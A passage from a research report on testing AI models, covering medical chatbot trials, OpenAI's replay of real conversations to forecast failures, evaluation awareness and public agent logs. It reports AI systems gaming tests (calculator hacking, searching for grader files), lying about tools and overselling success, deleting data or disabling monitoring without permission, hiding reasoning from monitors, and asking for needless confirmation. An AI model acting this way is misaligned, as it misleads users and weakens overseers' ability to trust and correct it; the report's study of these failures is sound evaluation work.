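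Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults and randomly assigned them to use one of the three models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. For each scenario, participants named the conditions they had considered and chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The right course was the one the three doctors had agreed on, and four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

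| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right course of action | below 44.2% | below 44.2% | below 44.2% |

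The participants with chatbots did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they did worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users had named one, for example, about 47% of the control group would have.

In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary details, though in 7 of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. The models' replies were also hard to use. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and the ones participants chose were not much more likely to be correct. In about half or more of the conversations in which a model mentioned a relevant condition, the participant's final answer did not include one. Two people described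 very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Giving a model the whole scenario, as the researchers did, in effect simulated a user who described the case as completely as a doctor would, but ordinary people do not know which symptoms matter. Testing models on exam questions has the same weakness. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions on the relevant conditions from a medical exam benchmark, and found that in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

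Developers often try to solve this problem by having a second language model play the patient. In 300 such conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the real participants. They also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. Their results barely predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than another for choosing a course of action, people scored only about 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated.

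Better sampling can help, even without access to private conversations. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, about £3,000 in total, though the staff time surely cost far more. The trial still differed from real illness because participants were playing a role, without pain or fear, and the scenarios covered common conditions. The researchers expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether people using them will do better too.

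### Newer tests of medical chatbots

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports its answers to 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. The chatbot recognised classic emergencies such as strokes, but it underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies overall. For a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for instance, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI replied that the test did not reflect typical use, because the chatbot is designed for people to ask follow-up questions and add context.

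*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) gives some support to OpenAI's objection. It presented cases in two formats to five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models judged urgency correctly 63.6% of the time when they had to choose a single letter without asking questions, and 70.1% of the time with more natural prompts. The format of a test can therefore make a model look worse than it is. But the models were still wrong in about 30% of cases with the more natural prompts, and researchers had written those prompts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that medical tests of models generally start after someone has turned the patient's situation into a clear question, the step that many Oxford participants found difficult.

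A chatbot might help with that step by asking more questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), Google researchers had 130 people discuss their own health questions with a model that seeks context. The participants preferred it to the standard version, but user approval misled OpenAI about GPT-4o.

Studies with real patients have had better results than the Oxford trial. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of a platform built for assessing symptoms. Patients who used it were less uncertain and used health care more appropriately. A tool built only for this purpose may avoid some of the problems of a general chatbot.

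Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a clinic study in which doctors watched every conversation. They never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, though they corrected or added to up to six. By the rule of three, with zero stops in 98 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The study took place at one hospital, had no comparison group and was funded by Google's parent company, so it cannot show whether the patients were better off with the chatbot.

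Even a good trial with real patients can go out of date. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google employees, points out that people change their prompts and expectations as they gain experience with a model. It recommends continued monitoring after release for this reason, but warns that monitoring may be limited because different organisations hold the data.

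## Can replaying real conversations forecast a new model's failures?

Before releasing some of its recent models, OpenAI had them answer messages that ChatGPT users had sent to an older model. It calls this method deployment simulation. Because the messages are real, OpenAI doesn't have to guess what users will ask. The method predicts a failure rate, which OpenAI can compare with the real rate after release. Williams and colleagues tried it on conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, using only the ChatGPT traffic that OpenAI is allowed to reuse.

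### From old conversations to a forecast

Suppose OpenAI is about to replace GPT-5.2 with GPT-5.4. It draws a random sample of user messages from recent GPT-5.2 conversations. For each message, it deletes everything that came after it in the conversation, and GPT-5.4 writes the next reply. The user never sees this reply, so the method tests only one reply per conversation. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

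An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of failure that nobody was tracking. If it finds one, the researchers add it to their list and write a grader for it, a prompt that tells a language model what to look for. They freeze all the graders before making the forecast. The forecast for each failure is approximately its share of the replayed replies, so 20 cases of harassment in 200,000 replies give a forecast of about 10 per 100,000. The exact formula is (K + ½) / (N + 1) for K failures in N replies, which prevents a forecast of zero for a failure that did not appear. After the release, the same graders grade a sample of the new model's real replies.

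Freezing the graders makes the comparison fair, but it also lets an inaccurate grader produce an accurate forecast. If a grader misses half of all harassment both before and after the release, the two rates will still match. The comparison therefore tests how well OpenAI can predict what its graders will flag. Separate evidence is needed to show that the graders flag the right replies, and OpenAI had validated many of the graders for earlier safety reports.

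The study used 1.3 million conversations, about 700,000 from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from each of the three earlier models. Eleven of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour concerned harmful content, such as harassment or extremist propaganda, and nine concerned conduct, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts on a public research archive on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts.

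### Predicting the direction of change

For a release decision, OpenAI may mainly want to know whether a failure will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with the company's usual set of hard prompts across three releases, for the nine kinds of harmful content those prompts covered. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of the 27 comparisons. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, and the hard prompts in 7.

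Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism. All the models passed every hard prompt on that subject, so the test could not detect any difference between them, but the real rate rose, fell and rose again. The simulation's only miss was on sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the real rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

The simulation had no such advantage on smaller changes. It was right in 8 of the other 14 comparisons and the hard prompts were right in 9, both about as good as a coin toss. A wrong prediction matters less when the rate barely changes, but a developer cannot know beforehand which rates will change.

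It therefore also helps to select the comparisons by what the simulation predicted instead of by what happened. The simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of the 27 comparisons, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in 10 of those 12. This is good evidence that a large predicted change in harmful content deserves attention, although it comes from only three releases by one company.

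### The comparison with assuming no change

The forecasts of exact rates were usually close. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

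| | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The results did not support Williams and colleagues' prediction that the simulation would beat a much simpler forecast, which assumes that the new model will fail exactly as often as the old one. The simulation was better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, which means that if the two methods were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well by chance about two times in three.

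They scored each forecast by how surprising it made the outcome. If a forecast gives a failure the probability p, and the graders flag K of N real replies, its score is

−(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)) / N

and a lower score is better. This rule gives common failures much more weight. Forecasting half the true rate costs about 100 times as much for a failure that occurs 300 times per 100,000 replies as for one that occurs 3 times. The overall result therefore depends on a few categories. The simulation gained most on lying about tools and lost almost exactly as much on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking then added a further large loss.

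An earlier version of the analysis was more favorable to the simulation, with a p-value of 0.20. But a transcription error gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the simple forecast look worse than it was. Williams and colleagues found the error after seeing the outcomes, and reported the correction even though it weakened the case for their method.

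The failure to beat the simple forecast matters because a developer that monitors its current model already knows that model's rates. It also makes the study's correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates, measured on a logarithmic scale across three releases, less impressive. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's old rates. Both are high mainly because fabricated facts are always far more common than extremist propaganda, which a developer knows without any simulation.

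The simulation was more useful when the real rate changed substantially. Of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in 8. Of the other 9 categories, it was closer in only 3. So the simulation tended to add errors when the new model behaved much like the old one.

A developer that compared the GPT-5.4 forecasts with GPT-5.2's observed rates would have seen eight apparent changes by a factor of at least 1.5. Three were in the wrong direction, with harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking forecast to fall when their real rates rose. Comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one is safer, because errors common to both cancel out. Williams and colleagues did this when they predicted directions, and OpenAI does the same in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026),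 which predicts, for example, that sexual content will rise by about 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies.

### Calculator hacking and the source of the errors

GPT-5.1 showed a new behavior that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as though it had run a search, so a user might wrongly believe it had looked something up. OpenAI treats this as a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to satisfy its training signal without doing what its developers wanted.

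The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. In 700,000 replies, that is the difference between about 12 cases and 246, far too large to be chance. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been more accurate, since that was only about three times too low. The simulation predicted a large fall from that rate, but the rate rose.

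Williams and colleagues traced such errors to two possible sources. The simulated environment might have differed from the real one, or the conversations might have changed between the two models. To separate them, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. If this replay gives a rate s, the ratio of the observed rate to the forecast splits into two factors:

observed / forecast = (observed / s) × (s / forecast)

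The first factor compares the same model on the same conversations in real use and simulation, so it measures the error from the environment. The second compares two simulations that differ only in whether the conversations came from users of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.2.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the environment must therefore account for a factor of at least 21 / 2.5, or about 8. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between their software for generating replies and the software that serves ChatGPT users, which they say they have since fixed.

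This is fairly good news for the method, since engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But the researchers could split the error like this only after GPT-5.4 had real users. Before a release, a developer can run the same check on the old model by replaying its conversations with that same model and comparing the result with what really happened. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 before releasing GPT-5.6. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for other misbehaviour, and several of the errors for other misbehaviour were too large to be due to chance. A good result on the old model is reassuring, but the new model may use its tools in ways that expose a different flaw in the simulation.

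OpenAI changed its simulation software so much between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 that it could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with the real rates. It says it will prioritize such comparisons in future reports. Until it publishes them, the GPT-5.4 study remains the best evidence of how accurate the forecasts are.

Changes in the conversations still affect failure rates, which often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. OpenAI's changes to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this variation. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period to get broad coverage, but they now think the most recent ones would probably give better forecasts.

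The audit for new failures would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. This was the only significant new misbehaviour the researchers knew of in ChatGPT traffic during the study, so the audit succeeded in the only case available, a fairly common failure they already knew about. After GPT-5.4's release, they audited about 700,000 real conversations and found nothing new. They assumed the audit would notice any failure that appeared at least ten times. For them to be confident of ten appearances, a failure had to be common enough to appear about 20 times on average, or once in 35,000 replies. The audit could easily have missed anything rarer.

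### Does the model know it is in a test?

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. OpenAI says it has already influenced the results of tests of whether models pursue their developers' intended goals. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, its test results will be too favourable, even if the test cases closely match real use.

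Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They had a separate copy of the model read a whole conversation and judge whether it came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for statements that someone was testing its alignment. Separately, they searched it for reasoning about graders or oversight, which OpenAI calls metagaming.

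| | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector judged it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Model stated that it was in an alignment test | 0.018% | Within 2.6 times the real rate | 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests |
| Model reasoned about graders or oversight | 0.12% | Within 2.6 times the real rate | 0.84% to 76% |

The detector recognised ordinary tests mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or requests to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests were mostly from people trying out the model or seeking help with school assignments. Replayed conversations have the same mix of formats as real ones, so the detector's similar results for both are unsurprising.

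The similarity is reassuring, but this was an easy case because GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations. In a real forecast, an older model would have written the earlier replies, and the new model might detect that their style differs from its own. The detector also assessed one conversation at a time, so it could have missed small differences that a side-by-side comparison would reveal.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes such a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The researchers summarised tasks from logs of the institute's own staff using Claude Code, then reran them in a simulation where one language model played the user and the tools while another did the work. They also ran invented tasks that gave the model a chance to sabotage safety research. They then showed Claude models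 pairs of transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from a test.

On the ordinary tasks, the models could hardly tell the simulation from the real logs. The best one, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than guessing. But all the models could recognise the sabotage tasks as tests, often because the situations were more sensitive than those in the logs.

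Souly and colleagues distinguish between cases where a model suspects it is being tested because the environment is unrealistic and cases where the task itself makes it suspicious. Better simulation can reduce the first kind of suspicion, but the second may be unavoidable because many dangerous tasks are ones that people do not yet give to models. Task-driven suspicion would also distort the test less, since a model that became suspicious of the same task in real use would probably behave the same way there. Replay mostly avoids task-driven suspicion because it uses everyday conversations, but those conversations contain few opportunities for serious sabotage.

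Souly and colleagues also counted how often models mentioned a possible test without being asked. The Opus 4.5 version did so in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. GPT-5 never did, but the institute could not read its chain of thought.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers Beam, an open-weight model from the AI company Reflection. It compares how often Beam mentioned being tested when given safety tests with how often it did so when given prompts based on WildChat, a public dataset of ChatGPT conversations that stood in for real use. The rates were similar except in jailbreak tests, which are meant to trick a model into breaking its rules. In those tests, Beam sometimes remarked on the trick, and Reflection thinks this may be helpful.

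This method is cheap and needs no private logs, but it misses anything a model notices and doesn't mention. Reflection warns that silence does not show that a model is unaware. The result also may not apply to other tests. During biology tasks, Beam was clearly treating the work as a test, because it searched its environment for files whose names suggested graders, rubrics or expected answers. It found nothing useful.

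Evaluation awareness can also bias results in either direction. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), the UK institute's study of an Anthropic model after a security incident, separates two beliefs. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may take risks it would avoid with real systems and so look worse than it is, while one that recognises a test of its alignment may hold back and look better. A single rate of evaluation awareness does not show which way the results are biased.

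If a model is highly aware that it is being tested, even an excellent test result may be worth little. According to the news site Transformer, GPT-6 Astra rarely misbehaved in tests by Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, but Apollo did not consider this substantial evidence about the model's alignment because Astra had shown more evaluation awareness.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

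Replay is much harder with coding agents, which read files, run programs and send requests over the internet. One task may involve hundreds of such steps. By the time of the replay, the files and websites may have changed, and rebuilding them exactly is often impractical. Running an unreleased model on live systems instead would be dangerous, since it might delete data or leak secrets.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools. When the new coding model issued a command, the simulator wrote the response the real tool would probably have given. They tested this by using GPT-5.5 to replay about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used Codex with GPT-5.4.

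The simulator had four kinds of help. It could read the original session and return the same result if the new model issued the same command as the old one. It had a copy of the code from the time of the session, in an isolated container where it could run commands that needed no outside access. It could search a database of earlier commands and responses to see what real ones looked like. It also had read-only access to some network services.

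The realism test showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the real and simulated continuations of a session in random order, and the judge had to pick the real one. Without the extra help, the judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

A judge could mistake a simulation for a real session even if the simulation gave the wrong failure rates. Williams and colleagues therefore also replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, and the rates of misbehaviour were close to those in the real sessions. The 49.5% may somewhat overstate the simulation's realism, because the researchers had spent eight rounds improving the simulator against successive versions of this judge. When OpenAI later simulated GPT-5.6 Sol's coding sessions and used that model as the judge, the simulation passed for real 42% of the time.

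The GPT-5.6 simulation was still useful as a warning, because it suggested that the new model would more often take serious actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as disabling monitoring or deleting cloud data without permission. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use. In one case, a user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others and may have destroyed unsaved work.

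Other researchers are trying to make simulated sessions more convincing without rebuilding the original ones. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* tests two techniques that work best together.

The first technique in this 2026 paper has the simulator draft several responses, ask a copy of the tested model how to make them more realistic, and continue with the most convincing one. The second places the tested model inside the kind of software that real coding agents use.

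*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) uses a simulator to continue real agent sessions. A judge compares each continuation with real sessions, a third of which contain misbehaviour, so that the judge cannot identify the simulation by misbehaviour alone. The researchers also measure how often the original session passes as real against the same comparison set. If the continuation passes much less often, the simulator has made the session less realistic.

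### Failures that replay can miss

Replay cannot find failures too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI does not expect its experiments to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A million replays have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. If none of those replays shows a particular failure, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on its rate of about three in a million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the riskiest conversations and then correcting for the unrepresentative mix. This could greatly reduce the compute needed to find rare failures, provided that old conversations can trigger them at all.

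Old conversations may not trigger failures that depend on new abilities, such as those of OpenAI's long-running internal model. Trial use can help reveal these failures. For its GPT-5.6 coding forecast, OpenAI included sessions in which its staff used a nearly finished version of the model. But few outside evaluators could do the same, and OpenAI's staff use the model differently from its customers.

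Many of the graders also need to read the model's reasoning. For instance, the grader for fabricated facts looks for replies that present something as true even though the chain of thought indicates it is not. If a model stops writing down such doubts, the measured rate will fall even if the model deceives users as often as before.

This problem already complicates OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra. In a replay of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI found that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. If the graders caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 38% of Astra's, flags would fall by about 53% even if both models misbehaved equally often. Such a large drop in detection seems unlikely, because Astra evaded OpenAI's monitors mainly when the company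 had told it to try. Still, some of the drop in flags could come from reasoning that is harder to read.

The forecasts are also of little use to customers whose conversations OpenAI left out, such as a bank whose advisers upload prospectuses. Changes in conversations from one model to the next threw the forecasts off by at most a factor of about 2.5, but that finding covers only ChatGPT users. The bank's conversations could differ from theirs by much more than theirs changed between models. The bank could reasonably treat the forecast tripling of lies about tools as a warning to check for them, but it should not expect 198 cases in every 100,000 of its own replies.

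## What can be tested without access to private logs?

Academics, auditors and government agencies can replay conversations through a new model as OpenAI does, but they need conversations that anyone may use. The main public source is WildChat, a dataset of about a million chatbot conversations. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI collected it between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a public website. Users first had to agree that their data might be published.

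There are good reasons to doubt that WildChat resembles current use. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) cites research that found heavy users dominate WildChat, compared with a random sample of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. People who know that strangers may read their conversations probably leave out sensitive matters. The conversations also took place before most people had used a chatbot that could search the web, run programs or work on a task for an hour.

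### How well WildChat predicts failures in ChatGPT

OpenAI could measure how much these differences matter because it knows how often its models fail in real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting forecasts of failure rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent conversations. If a failure occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies, a forecast that is too high or too low by the average factor would be about 24 or 4 with WildChat, and about 18 or 6 with the private data.

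Forecasts this rough can separate common failures from rare ones, but they are not much use for choosing between similar models. For a given kind of failure, forecasts based on WildChat correctly identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When OpenAI replayed its own conversations, it correctly predicted the direction of change in 20 of 27 comparisons (74%), but those covered only harmful content and successive releases.

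Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 kinds of failure. They report that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65, compared with 0.91 in the main study, which used private conversations and covered fewer models.

Old conversations can also reveal failures that first appear in later models. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, long after the last WildChat conversation, but GPT-5.1 did it about as often on replayed WildChat conversations as in real use. People were presumably already asking chatbots to do arithmetic in 2023, so the old prompts were enough to trigger the new behavior.

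Outside testers also generally cannot read the chain of thought that many of OpenAI's graders rely on. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error in forecasts of misconduct rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. With their larger set of models, Sheahan and Carroll found a rise from 3.6 to 4.0. Forecasts of how often a model hides its uncertainty worsened much more than the average, becoming about three times less accurate. This makes sense because, without the reasoning, a grader has less evidence that the model was uncertain.

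Sheahan and Carroll also ran the WildChat conversations with the safety systems OpenAI uses in ChatGPT. An outsider using the model through the API may get different replies, and neither study measured how much error that would add.

### Why WildChat is weak on agents

WildChat's errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of failure that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents than for the other kinds. The six include lying about tools, claiming to have finished work and promising to work in the background.

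The factor of 37 is not the typical error for these six categories. They make up most of the misconduct categories, for which the average error was only 3.6, so the two figures must have been averaged differently. Nearly all the forecasts were within a factor of 11, so a few very large misses probably account for most of the gap. A tester would still have trouble using the forecasts, because nothing in WildChat shows which ones are far off.

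The problem is partly that the sampled conversations were short. About two-thirds contained no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. The real rates in this comparison came from ChatGPT, where agents do far less of the work than in Codex, so WildChat might predict the failures of coding agents even less well than it predicts ChatGPT's.

### Using WildChat for other developers' models

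A public dataset seems most valuable for testing models whose developers publish no forecasts of their own. But OpenAI needed private data to measure WildChat's accuracy, and it checked only its own models. An outsider who replays WildChat with Anthropic's or Google's models gets a failure rate without knowing whether it is off by a factor of 2 or 20. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat may suit OpenAI's models unusually well because it consists of old ChatGPT conversations. A developer whose customers mostly use agents might see errors closer to those in the six weak categories.

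Williams and colleagues ask other developers to run the same check. The check would reveal little about customers, because each developer would only have to publish its error for each kind of failure.

Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat to compare developers. They sent 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained any misaligned behaviour. They gave it no list of failures, because companies disagree about what content is acceptable. They compared the ranking with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour, such as deception or undermining oversight. Eleven models appeared in both rankings. Of the 55 pairs of these models, 53 were in the same order, and the rank correlation was 0.973.

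The close agreement is surprising because the two tests are so different. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that WildChat may measure a general tendency to behave safely, which also shows when the stakes are high. Their more cautious explanation is that common failures, such as making things up or agreeing to requests too readily, largely determine Petri's overall scores too. In that case, the agreement would be weak evidence of how the models behave in dangerous situations. They are unsure which explanation is right.

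The second explanation seems safer to assume, since everyday prompts give models few chances to misbehave seriously. Some of the agreement may also reflect the models' ages, because both sets of scores follow a similar trend over time. Petri's scores are not real failure rates, so matching them does not show that WildChat predicts how often another company's model fails in use.

Sheahan and Carroll also worried that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. They repeated the comparison with o3 as the judge, and only 5 of the 105 pairs changed order. But o3 is an OpenAI model too, so this check would not reveal a bias that both judges share.

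### Conversations donated by users

Researchers can get newer conversations by asking users to donate them. In 2023, Tech Policy Press' *Beyond Red Teaming* urged AI companies to make such donations easy, arguing that each extra step deters people and makes the sample less representative. ChatGPT users can now download their whole history as a file. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), researchers recruited 300 people who obtained their histories under European data-protection law and donated them.

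Researchers can collect conversations on a large scale through donation. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) draws on 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, countries that earlier research of this kind had mostly neglected. But each person donated about 160 conversations on average, and one person's conversations tend to be alike. If their correlation is 0.1, the approximation used earlier for prompt templates implies that the collection is about as informative as 12,000 independent conversations. That is too few to measure a failure that occurs a few times per 100,000 replies.

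Donated histories have a major advantage over WildChat because they contain the replies people got from recent models. A researcher with enough histories from Claude users could estimate how often Claude fails and check a WildChat forecast against that estimate, without Anthropic's help.

The result would describe the donors, who may not be typical users. *Bowling with ChatGPT* accepted only people with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. Of its 300 participants, 61% were men and only four were 65 or older. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared 237 people who donated their chats from Character.AI, an app for talking to artificial characters, with participants who declined. Donors were more likely to be single, had used the app for longer and disclosed more about themselves. The researchers corrected for this with a statistical model of who donates, but the model could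 only use traits they had measured.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports a more encouraging comparison between people who donated data and people who did not. The researchers already had data on the ChatGPT use of 767 people, and asked them to donate their history on the survey site Prolific as well. The 425 who did had used ChatGPT about as often as the 342 who did not, with a median of roughly one conversation every four days in both groups. This is weak evidence that donors are typical, because all 767 were established ChatGPT users whom the researchers had already selected.

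Donated logs are unlikely to help much with business use. A bank's adviser may be happy to share questions about a holiday but presumably has no right to share a client's portfolio.

### Public records of agents at work

Programmers have begun to leave detailed public records of how they use agents. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories. The programmers had chosen to install a tool that logs their sessions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combined part of this dataset with sessions exported by another tool, for a total of 20,574.

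Outsiders can use these records to measure failures in real use directly. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research organisation Transluce, which found that agents seriously evaded monitoring in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions and seriously oversold their success in 1.8%. Other researchers have turned the sessions into tests for new models, with a language model playing the programmer.

SWE-chat probably makes agents look more successful than they are, because a session enters the dataset only if the programmer saves the log alongside the code. A language model gave the sessions in the dataset an average success rating of 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions were abandoned and missing from the dataset, and those sessions deserved a score of zero, the average across all sessions would be 58.6.

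*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa et al., 2026) reduced this bias by not relying on volunteers. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, runs agents on its own servers and publicly displays their logs for public repositories. The researchers collected 635,886 sessions from 40,565 popular repositories, including sessions that ended in an error or whose code nobody accepted. The logs contain the prompts, the agent's reasoning and every command it ran.

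The size of the dataset does not make it representative. GitHub's own Copilot agent accounts for 98.8% of the recorded runs, and a quarter of the sessions have no record of which model was used. The dataset also leaves out private repositories and agents that programmers run on their own computers, so a bank's programmers would appear in it only if they worked on public code.

Public code could make these sessions easier to replay, because a tester can often look up the project's files. But Richards and colleagues did not collect the sequence of code changes, so the tester would have to infer from each log what the files looked like when the session began.

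The larger problem is that testers do not know how much failure rates in these records differ from those in private use. Sheahan and Carroll want developers to check public agent data against their own, as OpenAI did with WildChat. Baumann and colleagues could only partly check SWE-chat, using figures Anthropic had published about Claude Code. The agent worked for broadly similar lengths of time between user messages, but in SWE-chat it stopped to ask a question in only about 3% of turns, much less often than Anthropic had reported. An outsider cannot easily tell whether the users differed or the researchers counted stops differently.

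### Published statistics as weights

Developers' published statistics could also supply the shares that testers need to reweight a public dataset to match a company's traffic.

The corrected rate is only as accurate as those shares. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of how WildChat users write stories, points out that outsiders cannot verify the totals that companies publish. If the developer of the chatbot that fails in 1% of casual uses and 10% of professional ones reports that 30% of use is professional, the tester will estimate a failure rate of 3.7%. If the true share is 50%, the real rate is 5.5%.

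Even if the shares are accurate, their categories may be too broad. "Programming" could mean a question about one line of code or a day's unsupervised work on a whole project. A tester who gave extra weight to WildChat's short programming questions would learn little about long, unsupervised projects.

### Synthetic prompts that resemble private data

A developer can instead write artificial test cases and use private data only to find out which are realistic. Apple does this to improve its email summaries without collecting anyone's emails. It uses differential privacy, which adds random noise to put a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change a published result.

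Apple first has a language model write many messages, such as an invitation to play tennis, on different topics. It converts each message into a list of numbers that captures features such as topic, language and length, and sends these lists to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each device compares the lists with a few recent emails and picks the closest match. It then reports its choice with random noise added, so Apple learns which artificial messages were picked most often overall but not which one any device picked. Apple can then write variations on those messages, such as replacing tennis with football, and repeat the process.

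A simplified example shows how the noise works. Suppose there are 100 artificial messages, and each device reports its true choice half the time and a random message otherwise. If the true share for the tennis message is s, its share of the reports will be

0.5 × s + 0.5 × 1/100

If 5.5% of the reports name the tennis message, s is 10%. Apple can recover s even though it can't trust any single report.

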